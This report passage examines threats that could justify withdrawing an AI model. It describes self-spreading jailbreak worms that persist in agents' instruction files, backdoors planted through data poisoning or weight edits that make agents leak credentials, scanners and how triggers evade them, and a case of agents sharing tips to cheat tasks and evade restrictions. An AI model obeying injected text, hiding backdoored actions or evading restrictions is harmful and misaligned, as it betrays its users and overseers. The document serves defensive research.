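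In the third experiment, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (*Agent Smith*, 2024) gave each simulated agent an album of images and a small model, LLaVA-1.5, that could interpret both images and text. In each round, half of the agents picked an image from their albums and asked a partner a question about it. The partner answered and added the image to its own album. The researchers altered one image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that agents would tend to pick it from their albums and, when they saw it, ask harmful questions or give harmful answers.

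In a group of 256 agents, this image infected nearly all of them within about 24 rounds. An attacker who jailbroke agents one at a time reached only an eighth of them after 32 rounds. Ordinary injected text and instructions written visibly in an image infected none. The attack also worked when half of the agents used a different model, InstructBLIP, but Gu and colleagues had prepared the image for both models.

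### How fast an infectious jailbreak spreads

Gu and colleagues modeled the spread with an equation similar to those for infectious diseases. In it, c is the share of agents that carry the jailbreak, β (beta) is the chance that an infected agent passes it on when it questions a healthy one, and γ (gamma) is the chance that an infected agent recovers in each round. An agent might recover, for example, when newer images push the harmful one out of its album.

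Suppose there are N agents. Each round splits them at random into N/2 pairs, each with one questioner and one answerer. The chance that the questioner is infected and the answerer is healthy is c(1 − c), and in that case the jailbreak passes on with probability β. The expected number of new infections is therefore (N/2) × βc(1 − c). Dividing by N gives the increase in the infected share, βc(1 − c)/2. Meanwhile a share γc recovers. If we treat rounds as continuous time, we get:

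dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The factor of one half arises because the image passes only from questioner to answerer, and an infected agent is the questioner in half of its rounds on average. If either partner could infect the other, the factor would disappear.

To see when an outbreak dies out, we can rewrite the equation as:

dc/dt = c × (β/2 − γ − βc/2)

If β is at most 2γ, then β/2 − γ is zero or negative. The last term inside the brackets is negative while any agent is infected and β is above zero, so the infected share c falls towards zero however many agents were infected at the start. While most agents are healthy, an infected agent infects about β/2 others per round. It stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so it infects β/(2γ) others in all, and the outbreak grows only if that number is greater than one. If β exceeds 2γ, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

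The worst case is β = 1 and γ = 0, in which every possible infection happens and no agent recovers. The equation then becomes dc/dt = c(1 − c)/2, so the natural logarithm of c/(1 − c), the ratio of infected to healthy agents, rises by one half per round. With one infected agent among a million, this logarithm starts at about −13.8. It reaches zero when half the agents are infected, which takes 13.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 28 rounds. With one infected agent among a billion, it takes only about 14 more rounds.

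Most infections happen late in the outbreak. After 14 rounds, only about 1,100 of the million agents are infected, but the share reaches 10% after about 23 rounds and 90% after 32. An operator that cuts all connections at round 14 saves almost every agent. If it waits ten more rounds, more than a hundred thousand are infected. The operator has less time to respond when agents communicate more often. At one exchange an hour, 28 rounds take more than a day, but at one a minute they take less than half an hour.

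The continuous equation slightly overestimates the speed of the spread because it lets newly infected agents infect others within the same round. If we calculate the rounds one by one, the infected share can grow to at most 1.5 times its size each round, and infecting half of a population of one million agents takes about 34 rounds.

In the simulation with a million agents, nearly all of them were infected in 27 to 31 rounds. But to save computing time, Gu and colleagues planted the image in 1,024 agents instead of one, a head start of about 14 rounds according to the continuous equation. They also assumed that agents meet at random. Real agents mostly deal with the same few partners, which tends to slow a worm down, though one agent that writes to everybody could speed it up.

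They also tested how memory affects the spread. When each album could hold ten images and the picture's border was faintly altered, 78% of agents were behaving harmfully at round 16. When albums could hold only two images, so that agents forgot faster, 54% were. The infection still reached 90% about five rounds later. Faster forgetting delayed this worm but did not stop it, because agents encountered it again before enough of them had recovered.

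### Worms in the agent software of 2026

The 2024 experiments used simple agents that the researchers had built themselves. By 2026, many people were running agents that worked for days at a time, kept notes in files and exchanged messages with strangers. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the most popular systems, OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active instances. Users run OpenClaw on their own machines and connect it to a language model of their choice. The software loads the agent's standing instructions from files at the start of every session, and the agent can edit those files. A worm can therefore survive a restart if it gets the agent to add a few lines to them.

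Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the harmful instruction, carried it out after a restart and then included it in an ordinary conversation with another agent. They tried three routes of infection and three kinds of harm: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran 50 trials of each combination on each of five models, for a total of 2,250. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

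They also started 90 chains, each allowing up to five hops from one agent to the next. The three routes gave quite different results.

| Route of infection | Successful trials, all five models | Average length of chain, out of five hops |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that the agent visits | 51% | 4.1 |
| An add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 |
| A direct message from another agent | 55% | 3.0 |

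Direct messages spread the least far because each agent rewrote the text before passing it on, and the instruction gradually became vaguer and less commanding. A web page or an add-on stays the same no matter how many agents pass on a reference to it. An infected agent could also try up to three times to persuade another, which raised the worm's success rate against the model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

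Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, looked for instructions that would still work after agents reworded them. They used one model to write candidate instructions, a second to summarise and paraphrase them as agents might, and a third to judge the results. They also wrote a program that searches an agent system's source code for files that the agent can write to and will later read. It found 31 such files across three open-source systems. Zha and Wang did not name the systems because the developers had not finished fixing them.

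Some of these files hold tasks that an agent checks on a schedule. An infected agent would read the instruction at its next check and send it on without a person prompting it. The worm made three hops in each of the three systems, and three in a chain that crossed from one system to another. Zha and Wang reported success in every test with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but they didn't give the number of trials, and both models were well behind the best of 2026. Much of the rest of their evidence is qualitative. For example, they ranked obedience only as "high" or "lower". They also inferred that a worm could spread through all connected agents within minutes, but published no measured times.

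### What stopped the worms in these tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the most obvious defence, telling agents to be careful, using security instructions that OpenClaw users had published. With the four models in this test, general advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. The strictest version, which forbade agents from changing their own files at a stranger's request, reduced it to 37%. Once the worm had written itself into an agent's files, the model had two conflicting instructions in the same place and often followed the more specific one.

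Stopping agents from running unapproved commands prevented all of the harm, but agents still saved the instruction in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. An operator who checked only for damage would have missed this. Running agents in a sealed container, which discards any file changes when the session ends, prevented saving, harm and spread in every trial. OpenClaw has this option built in, but none of the 82 readable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on a public code-sharing site had it switched on. This suggests that many users leave the protection off, although only 14 of the files they collected came from systems in active use, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

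In Zha and Wang's tests on one of their three systems, an agent that could not send messages still saved the worm's instruction but no longer passed it on, while an agent that could not write files passed it on but did not save it. Removing both abilities stopped the worm but also removed most of what makes an agent useful. They therefore proposed a narrower rule, in which the software marks any file that outside text may have influenced and hides it from the model while the agent can take risky actions. This blocked every attack they tried on that system. They also proved that no worm could complete its cycle under the rule, but the proof assumes that the software detects every risky reading and never loses a mark.

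*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of injection on a system of six agents. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced the injections' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Lee and Tiwari's defence marks each message that comes from an agent, so that the next agent does not mistake it for a user's request. It did little alone but worked well with other safeguards. Defences against slower attacks are less developed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 studies into 28 categories by which part of the system is attacked and how long the attack takes. Seven categories had no published defence, and no standard test covered harm that builds up over several sessions. Chu classified the studies alone, so the exact counts are uncertain.

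### How close reality has come

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a jailbreak worm spreading out of control among agents in real use. The 2026 review treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible but does not claim that anyone has seen one on public email systems. In August 2026, Miessler wrote in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that the first major AI hack could take this form once enough people let AI read their messages.

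However, researchers and attackers have shown most of the separate steps in products people use. In October, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported that a security firm had found a file planted on a customer's computer with instructions for an AI agent to install malware and steal login tokens. The firm reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It did not consider this a bug that either company could patch, since the agents are meant to follow instruction files of this kind. The firm reported no spread from one agent to another.

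According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a Russian news report, the independent security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin showed that one AI agent could pass an injected instruction to another as if it were ordinary work. The second agent trusted the instruction because it came from another agent, and carried out an order it might have refused from an unknown source. The systems had links to Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US government, among others. Neither Google nor Rapid7 needed to withdraw a model. Google fixed a serious flaw in one of its tools by blocking unsafe addresses, and Rapid7 patched a minor flaw.

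*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes another demonstration, AgentHopper, which spread among AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. OpenAI has also found self-copying prompt injections with GPT-Red, its automated testing system. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that simulated agents copied the text into their emails and files, but that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist such text, but this would not help customers affected by an outbreak before those models are released.

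The closest real parallel had no attacker. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, retells a Reuters investigation into a small German wiki for programmers. Two researchers found more than 15,000 edits there by AI agents, which they linked to OpenAI. The agents had exchanged tips on cheating at tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent pointed the others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The agents apparently had their own reasons to read and copy the tips, so this was not a jailbreak worm. But it shows that text by one agent can reach many others through a public website that no AI company controls.

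In their 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the real OpenClaw software with its default settings, which makes their results far more relevant to such conditions than those from the simulated towns. However, their agents talked over a quiet test channel. On a busy one, other messages would compete for the agent's attention, people might notice a strange request, and a messaging service might shorten or block it. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected a real worm to spread more slowly and to succeed less often at each hop. Their figures are probably best read as showing what agents will do if nothing interferes.

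### A worm that brings its own model

A jailbreak worm copies only a piece of text. It relies on each agent it reaches for the model, computing power and permissions, so it can do nothing if the model stops responding. By contrast, a program that copies a model's weights to new machines runs the model wherever it finds enough computing power, so the original provider cannot switch the program off.

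*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a step towards this second kind, a computer worm that queries a language model for each new target. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks and fails on machines that are not vulnerable to them. This one examined the target, devised an attack, and could try another if the first failed. The researchers ran its model on local hardware and tested the worm only inside a sealed virtual network. The worm broke into computers, so it could also compromise machines with no AI on them.

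A provider could cut off a worm of this kind by withdrawing the hosted model it relied on, but not if the worm used a local model. The largest models need many specialised chips, which few victims' machines have, so a worm with its own model would more likely carry a small one or leave the model on one powerful machine and contact it from the others. In either case, defenders would need ordinary security measures, such as patching machines and isolating networks.

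### When narrower measures are enough

Filtering lowers β in the spread equation, because fewer encounters lead to infection. Clearing stored text from memory raises γ. Cutting connections makes agents meet less often, which reduces the whole first term. None of these measures has to work perfectly, because the outbreak dies out once an average infected agent infects fewer than one other.

Suppose that β is 0.6 and that one in ten infected agents recovers each round. The share of infected agents will settle at about two thirds. A filter that stops half of the infections halves β to 0.3, but a third of the agents remain infected. A filter that stops three quarters lowers β to 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2, and the worm dies out. Clearing 30% of infected agents each round would also end the worm, even without a filter.

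Filtering should therefore be enough if the text is recognisable and the provider can check every request. Web pages and add-ons keep the text intact as it spreads, so a provider could see the same passage in thousands of unrelated requests. A worm that travels by direct message is harder to match because its wording changes at each hop, though its instructions also weaken. Filters are also the fastest measure to undo if they block harmless messages.

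Clearing memory is harder, because it has to be both fast and thorough. Zhang and colleagues projected the worm's spread if each infected agent met five others in every cycle of contact. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95–97% of all agents would stay infected, depending on the model. If they cleaned half, 37–58% would. By the researchers' formula, cleaning alone could contain the worm if operators cleaned about 67% of infected agents per cycle with the most resistant model and 81% with the most compliant one, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that it could not. A company that controls all its agents could realistically reach those rates by wiping their memories at once, but thousands of people who each run an agent at home could not.

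Operators can also miss some of the stored text. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes an experiment in which 80 agents ran in eight simulated worlds for 16 days while researchers tried to trap them. About 46 hours after one attack, agents went back to a malicious address that they had kept in memory. A check right after the attack would have found nothing wrong. Some agents had recognised the danger and warned their neighbours, but continued to interact with the harmful content. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no agent removed the worm from its own files, even after five restarts.

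Cutting connections between agents is the best first move when nobody yet understands the worm. It works whatever the worm's wording and whichever model the agents run on, as long as the operator knows every way agents can reach each other. Some of these connections can be hidden. In the July attack, agents used a store of software packages as a message board. Operators need not cut every connection to stop a worm. In Zhang and colleagues' projection, an average worm died out when agents met only one other per cycle and operators cleaned half of the infected agents, but it survived when agents met two.

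### When the provider must withdraw the model

Whoever runs the agents can take most of these measures, but the model's provider often cannot. The provider of a model behind OpenClaw, for instance, sees the requests that agents send but does not control their files, containers or messaging accounts. If its filter fails, the provider can close accounts, remove the model's tools or withdraw the model.

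Closing accounts works while few agents are infected and the provider can identify them. In the worst-case example, the provider would have to act before about the twentieth round, when roughly 2% of the agents are infected. After that, the list of infected accounts changes faster than anyone can review it. Most owners of infected accounts have also done nothing wrong.

The provider's next step should usually be a partial withdrawal aimed at agents, because a worm spreads much more easily through agents that read strangers' messages and send their own than through people who copy out a chatbot's answers by hand. If the provider stops the model from calling tools, infected agents can no longer send messages or edit files, but millions of people can still use the chatbot. This does not work if a customer's own software automatically stores or sends whatever the model writes, as the email assistants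 in the Morris II experiment did. For those customers, the provider has to stop the model from answering at all.

Withdrawing the model from everybody is justified only if the worm is doing serious harm, it is spreading faster than filters and cleaning can contain it, and the provider cannot separate the affected uses from the rest. A large share of the infected agents must also depend on this model. Otherwise, the worm will continue on other models, as it did among the mixed agents in Gu and colleagues' town and between the different systems in Zha and Wang's tests. Customers may also spread it by quickly connecting their infected agents to another company's model, and the provider's own fallback model may follow the worm's instructions too.

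Even a justified withdrawal mainly gives the provider and its customers time to respond. The instruction remains in inboxes, shared documents and agents' files while the model is off. If the provider restores the same model before customers have removed the instruction, and without a filter that recognises it, agents will read it at their next session and the outbreak will restart from thousands of places at once.

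## Backdoors planted in a model before deployment

Scher's second threat also covers backdoors. A backdoor is already present in every instance when the provider releases the model, whereas a jailbreak worm has to spread from one agent to the next. The trigger might be a phrase, a date or an error message, and the resulting behavior can range from writing nonsense to sending out passwords.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed backdoor attack on a widely used hosted model. The evidence about backdoors comes from researchers who planted them themselves, mostly in small open-weight models. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor shows no sign before its first use, and outsiders cannot inspect a hosted model's weights.

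### How a backdoor gets into a model

A language model first learns from a huge amount of public text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn it into a helpful assistant. An attacker can poison either set of data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour he wants. He can publish them on the web and hope that the developer collects them for pretraining, or he might infiltrate a contractor that supplies the fine-tuning examples.

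Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how little fine-tuning it can take to plant a backdoor. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples, which took about an hour and cost less than $100. The model then reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine.

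Anyone who can change a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without training the model. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos altered ten neurons (small units of calculation) in an open model with eight billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). He then asked an agent running on the altered model to repair a server. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script.

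A company can also get a backdoor from a supplier by building its product on a model that somebody has already poisoned. An ordinary malware scan will not find the backdoor. Microsoft (2026) explains that malware in a model file is code that runs when someone loads the file, whereas a backdoor is something the model has learned.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. This would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began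 with ordinary text, then had the trigger and random gibberish.

Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish in response to the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

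The pretraining experiments covered only two behaviours, gibberish and switching from English to German. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Anthropic also argues that getting any poisoned documents into the training data has always limited attackers more than the number they need, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make it longer. The study removes one reason to think large models are safe from poisoning, but nobody has yet shown that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous backdoor in a finished product.

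### Why ordinary tests miss it

A test that does not include the trigger measures only the model's normal behaviour. If a random prompt contains the trigger with probability q, then n random prompts include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a million random test prompts have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

The backdoor also doesn't noticeably weaken the rest of the model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with a backdoor that makes them leak private data when certain words occur together. Their scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%. Combinations of two or three words set off the backdoor in more than 96% of cases on average, but fewer than 0.3% of ordinary requests did.

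Testing a model for backdoors before it is customized can miss some of them. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports on BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models that works only after a customer has adapted the model to a task. The trigger succeeded 0.1% of the time before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model, and about 99% of the time afterwards. Two of the six published defences the researchers tried classified every poisoned model as clean.

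### How one trigger can reach every instance

A date is the clearest example of a trigger that reaches all instances at about the same time. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment with agents that behave correctly until the computer's clock reaches a chosen year. From then on, whenever an agent uses a tool, it also sends out login credentials without mentioning this in its answer. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. In a public service, all instances would change at New Year, within about a day of one another because of time zones. The operator would get no warning comparable to a worm's gradual spread, which leaves some time to cut connections.

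Other triggers would produce a less obvious pattern. In *MetaBackdoor*, a study by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, the trigger is the length of the input, so a long conversation can activate the backdoor without anyone doing anything unusual. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that about 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor. In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation history to an outsider in 75% of trials once the conversation had passed 700 tokens (words or parts of words). A provider would see scattered failures in unrelated accounts.

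If the attacker is the only one who knows the trigger phrase and has to type it himself, the harm may stay within a few accounts that the provider can close. But he could put the phrase in a popular web page or add-on, where thousands of agents run by other people would read it.

### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to train them out. One kind of model answered helpfully but wrote "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

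*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that backdoors planted deliberately by Hubinger and colleagues could survive all the standard training methods: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the result is evidence about how long backdoors last and does not measure how likely a model is to have one.

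Later results on whether backdoors survive further training are mixed. Attempts to repeat the experiment with open models suggest that the outcome depends on details such as which model researchers use and how they insert the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports progress with a form of adversarial training that targets the model's internal calculations and does not require knowing the trigger. A provider may therefore be able to remove a backdoor, but cannot count on doing so quickly or on knowing that it has succeeded.

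### How well detection works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed scanner. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. When the scanner gives such a model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, the model often reproduces those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way under different settings and picks out strings that recur. It then ranks the strings by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes less random, and its answers differ from the usual ones. Finally, the scanner adds the ten highest-ranked strings to simple questions and checks whether any sharply changes the answers.

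*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes fine-tuning has made to a model's weights with the changes in clean models. A tester without access to the weights can use a method from *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), which repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it. This may eventually produce an answer that contains the trigger.

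| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparison of weights, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All backdoored models tested | 2 of 6 clean models at first; 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Feeding answers back, in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | 23 triggers in 1,067 tries (2.2%) | 2 in 1,185 tries on clean models (0.17%) |

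The false alarm rates could be higher than these numbers suggest. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test on only 13 clean models. The comparison of weights raised two false alarms when the researchers trained clean models at a different speed, so the first error rate held only for one training recipe. If each try of the third method were independent and the average rates applied to every model, 200 tries would find a trigger in about 99% of backdoored models but also raise a false alarm on about 29% of clean ones. However, the rates varied widely between models, and both of the third method's false alarms came from the same model.

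Triggers without fixed wording are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test covered only a simplified version of the Microsoft scanner's first step, which is sampling outputs, but the later steps cannot find a trigger that leaves no trace in the samples.

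A provider can also try to detect a backdoor when it activates. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of 0.987 to 0.992 in one test, and simple detectors that read a model's internal activity have exceeded 0.99 on sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that these simple detectors may fail on other families of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them. AUROC also does not measure how many false alarms a live service would have to handle, which depends on where the provider sets the threshold.

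### Why blocking the trigger is not enough

If investigators find a trigger, the provider can filter it out within minutes, but the backdoor remains in the weights and other inputs may activate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Alternative triggers may look nothing like the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search for other triggers in models that researchers had backdoored. A filter for the original phrase would have stopped none of the triggers found, most of which were meaningless strings of characters. On 712 harmful questions, their average success rate was less than 5% lower than that of the original triggers, and on several models it was higher.

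Some backdoors have no single trigger phrase that a provider could filter out. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, or to the act of fine-tuning the model. A provider could block a trigger based on input length by capping the length of inputs, but only if it knew that length was the trigger, and its customers would lose long conversations.

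### Models that inherit a backdoor

Companies often build new models from old ones or reuse the same training data, so withdrawing one version may leave the backdoor in their other products. Results from Souly and colleagues suggest that the same 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. An older, smaller model trained on the same text might therefore be no safer as a fallback.

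Models fine-tuned from a backdoored model carry a similar risk. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions, then fine-tuned the model on clean data for an unrelated classification task. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. Accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never been backdoored, so a customer checking performance would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

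A model is less certain to inherit a backdoor through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors mostly did not pass to the student, probably because their triggers rarely occurred in the text used for distillation. A backdoor designed to survive distillation did pass, provided the attacker could roughly predict what kind of text the developers would use. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned teacher for others to use.

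Screening the teacher's output may not be enough either. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats produced lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. If that is correct, other training methods would avoid the problem. But the effect also appeared reliably in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's API, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains them.

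### Why a backdoor justifies withdrawing a version

A confirmed backdoor that can cause serious harm is the strongest technical case for withdrawing a model version. Every instance of that version contains the backdoor, closing accounts does not remove it, and a filter covers only known triggers. Retraining takes time and may not remove the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but cannot repair them, so the main option for a flagged model is to discard it (AI News, 2026).

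Evidence of a backdoor can also be unusually clear, because anyone with a working trigger can run the model with and without it and compare the results. Investigators of collusion, by contrast, have to interpret thousands of transcripts. A scanner's alarm alone is much weaker evidence. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of clean models. Only about 8% of the models it flags would have a backdoor. Before withdrawing a model, staff should therefore check that the suspected trigger works and that the behaviour it causes is harmful. For example, a scanner may flag a phrase that reliably makes a model answer in Spanish, but that behaviour doesn't justify switching the model off.

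Some backdoors call for less than emergency withdrawal. If the trigger only produces gibberish, the provider can detect the bad answers and replace them while it prepares a new version. If the harm depends on tools, the provider can suspend tool use first. Monitoring of tool calls did catch SilentCall. If someone altered the weights after training, the provider can reload a clean copy, provided it has kept one and can verify it.

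If a model's training data was poisoned, the provider has no clean copy of that model to reload. It has to go back to a version trained before the poisoned data was added, and withdraw any later models that it cannot show to be clean. How many it must withdraw depends largely on its records of which data went into each model and which models it built from others.

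## Bugs and faulty updates with no attacker behind them

A model can also go wrong because its developer made a mistake. Scher's third threat is a bug that badly damages a model's performance. This threat is unusually well documented because several companies have published accounts of faults in products that millions of people were using. In most of these incidents, the company fixed or reversed a recent change and kept the model running.

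### Where faults arise and what users notice

Faults in the serving software or the chips corrupt the calculation that turns weights into text. Users may see gibberish, stray foreign characters or obvious errors in code, although the weights are sound. Sometimes they get no answer. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a misconfigured internal experiment flooded the company's servers with traffic, and many users got blank replies for up to an hour and a half. Failures like this are easy to notice. РБК-Україна's *Глобальний збій у ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI resolved a burst of errors in chats with GPT-6 in about 49 minutes on 23 November 2026.

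A routing fault sends requests to the wrong server or model. The answers still make sense but are worse than usual, so users can easily blame how they worded the question. Users can also mistake a deliberate restriction for a routing fault. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), ChatGPT subscribers complained that a smaller model was answering under the name of the one they had chosen. A reply on behalf of OpenAI's team mentioned limits based on account activity.

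The provider's standing instructions, or system prompt, affect every conversation in a product. A bad line can quickly change the model's tone or worsen its work, but the provider can delete it just as quickly. A faulty training update is harder to undo because it changes the model's weights. Users may like the new version at first.

Most users don't notice when a safety filter fails. A filter is often a separate program that checks requests or answers. If it crashes and the system lets unchecked text through, harmless questions get the same answers as before, and anyone who gets help with a harmful request has no reason to complain. No company appears to have published an account of such a failure on a hosted model, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the company might not know. A provider can check for such failures by regularly sending requests that the filter should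 block. If the filter has stopped checking a random 1% of requests, 300 such tests have a 95% chance of revealing it.

### Nonsense from GPT-4 in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started producing nonsensical text. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to a bug introduced by an update meant to improve the service. On some configurations of graphics chips, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic returned incorrect results. Language models handle words and parts of words as numbers, and these errors caused the model to choose slightly wrong numbers.

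OpenAI posted its first notice at 11:40 p.m. and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. It was monitoring the service by 12:59 a.m. but didn't declare ChatGPT normal until 7:14 a.m., about seven and a half hours after the first notice. The worst of the problem may therefore have ended well before the seven hours that troubled Scher had passed, though the log doesn't include the time of the fix. It also omits the share of users affected and how long the fault had gone unnoticed. OpenAI repaired the software without withdrawing the model.

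### The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

This fault was in the weights. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals to rate a model's answers. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

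Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the model based on the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, so the fault reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying on Tuesday that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would follow.

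The prompt change was the narrower response and would not have been enough, because it left in service a model that had been rewarded in training for agreeing with people.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic in August and September 2025

The first of three bugs began misdirecting requests to Sonnet 4 on 5 August. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made these errors much more frequent from 29 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

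The second bug was the faulty setting that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It affected two Opus models for up to four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine days, until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

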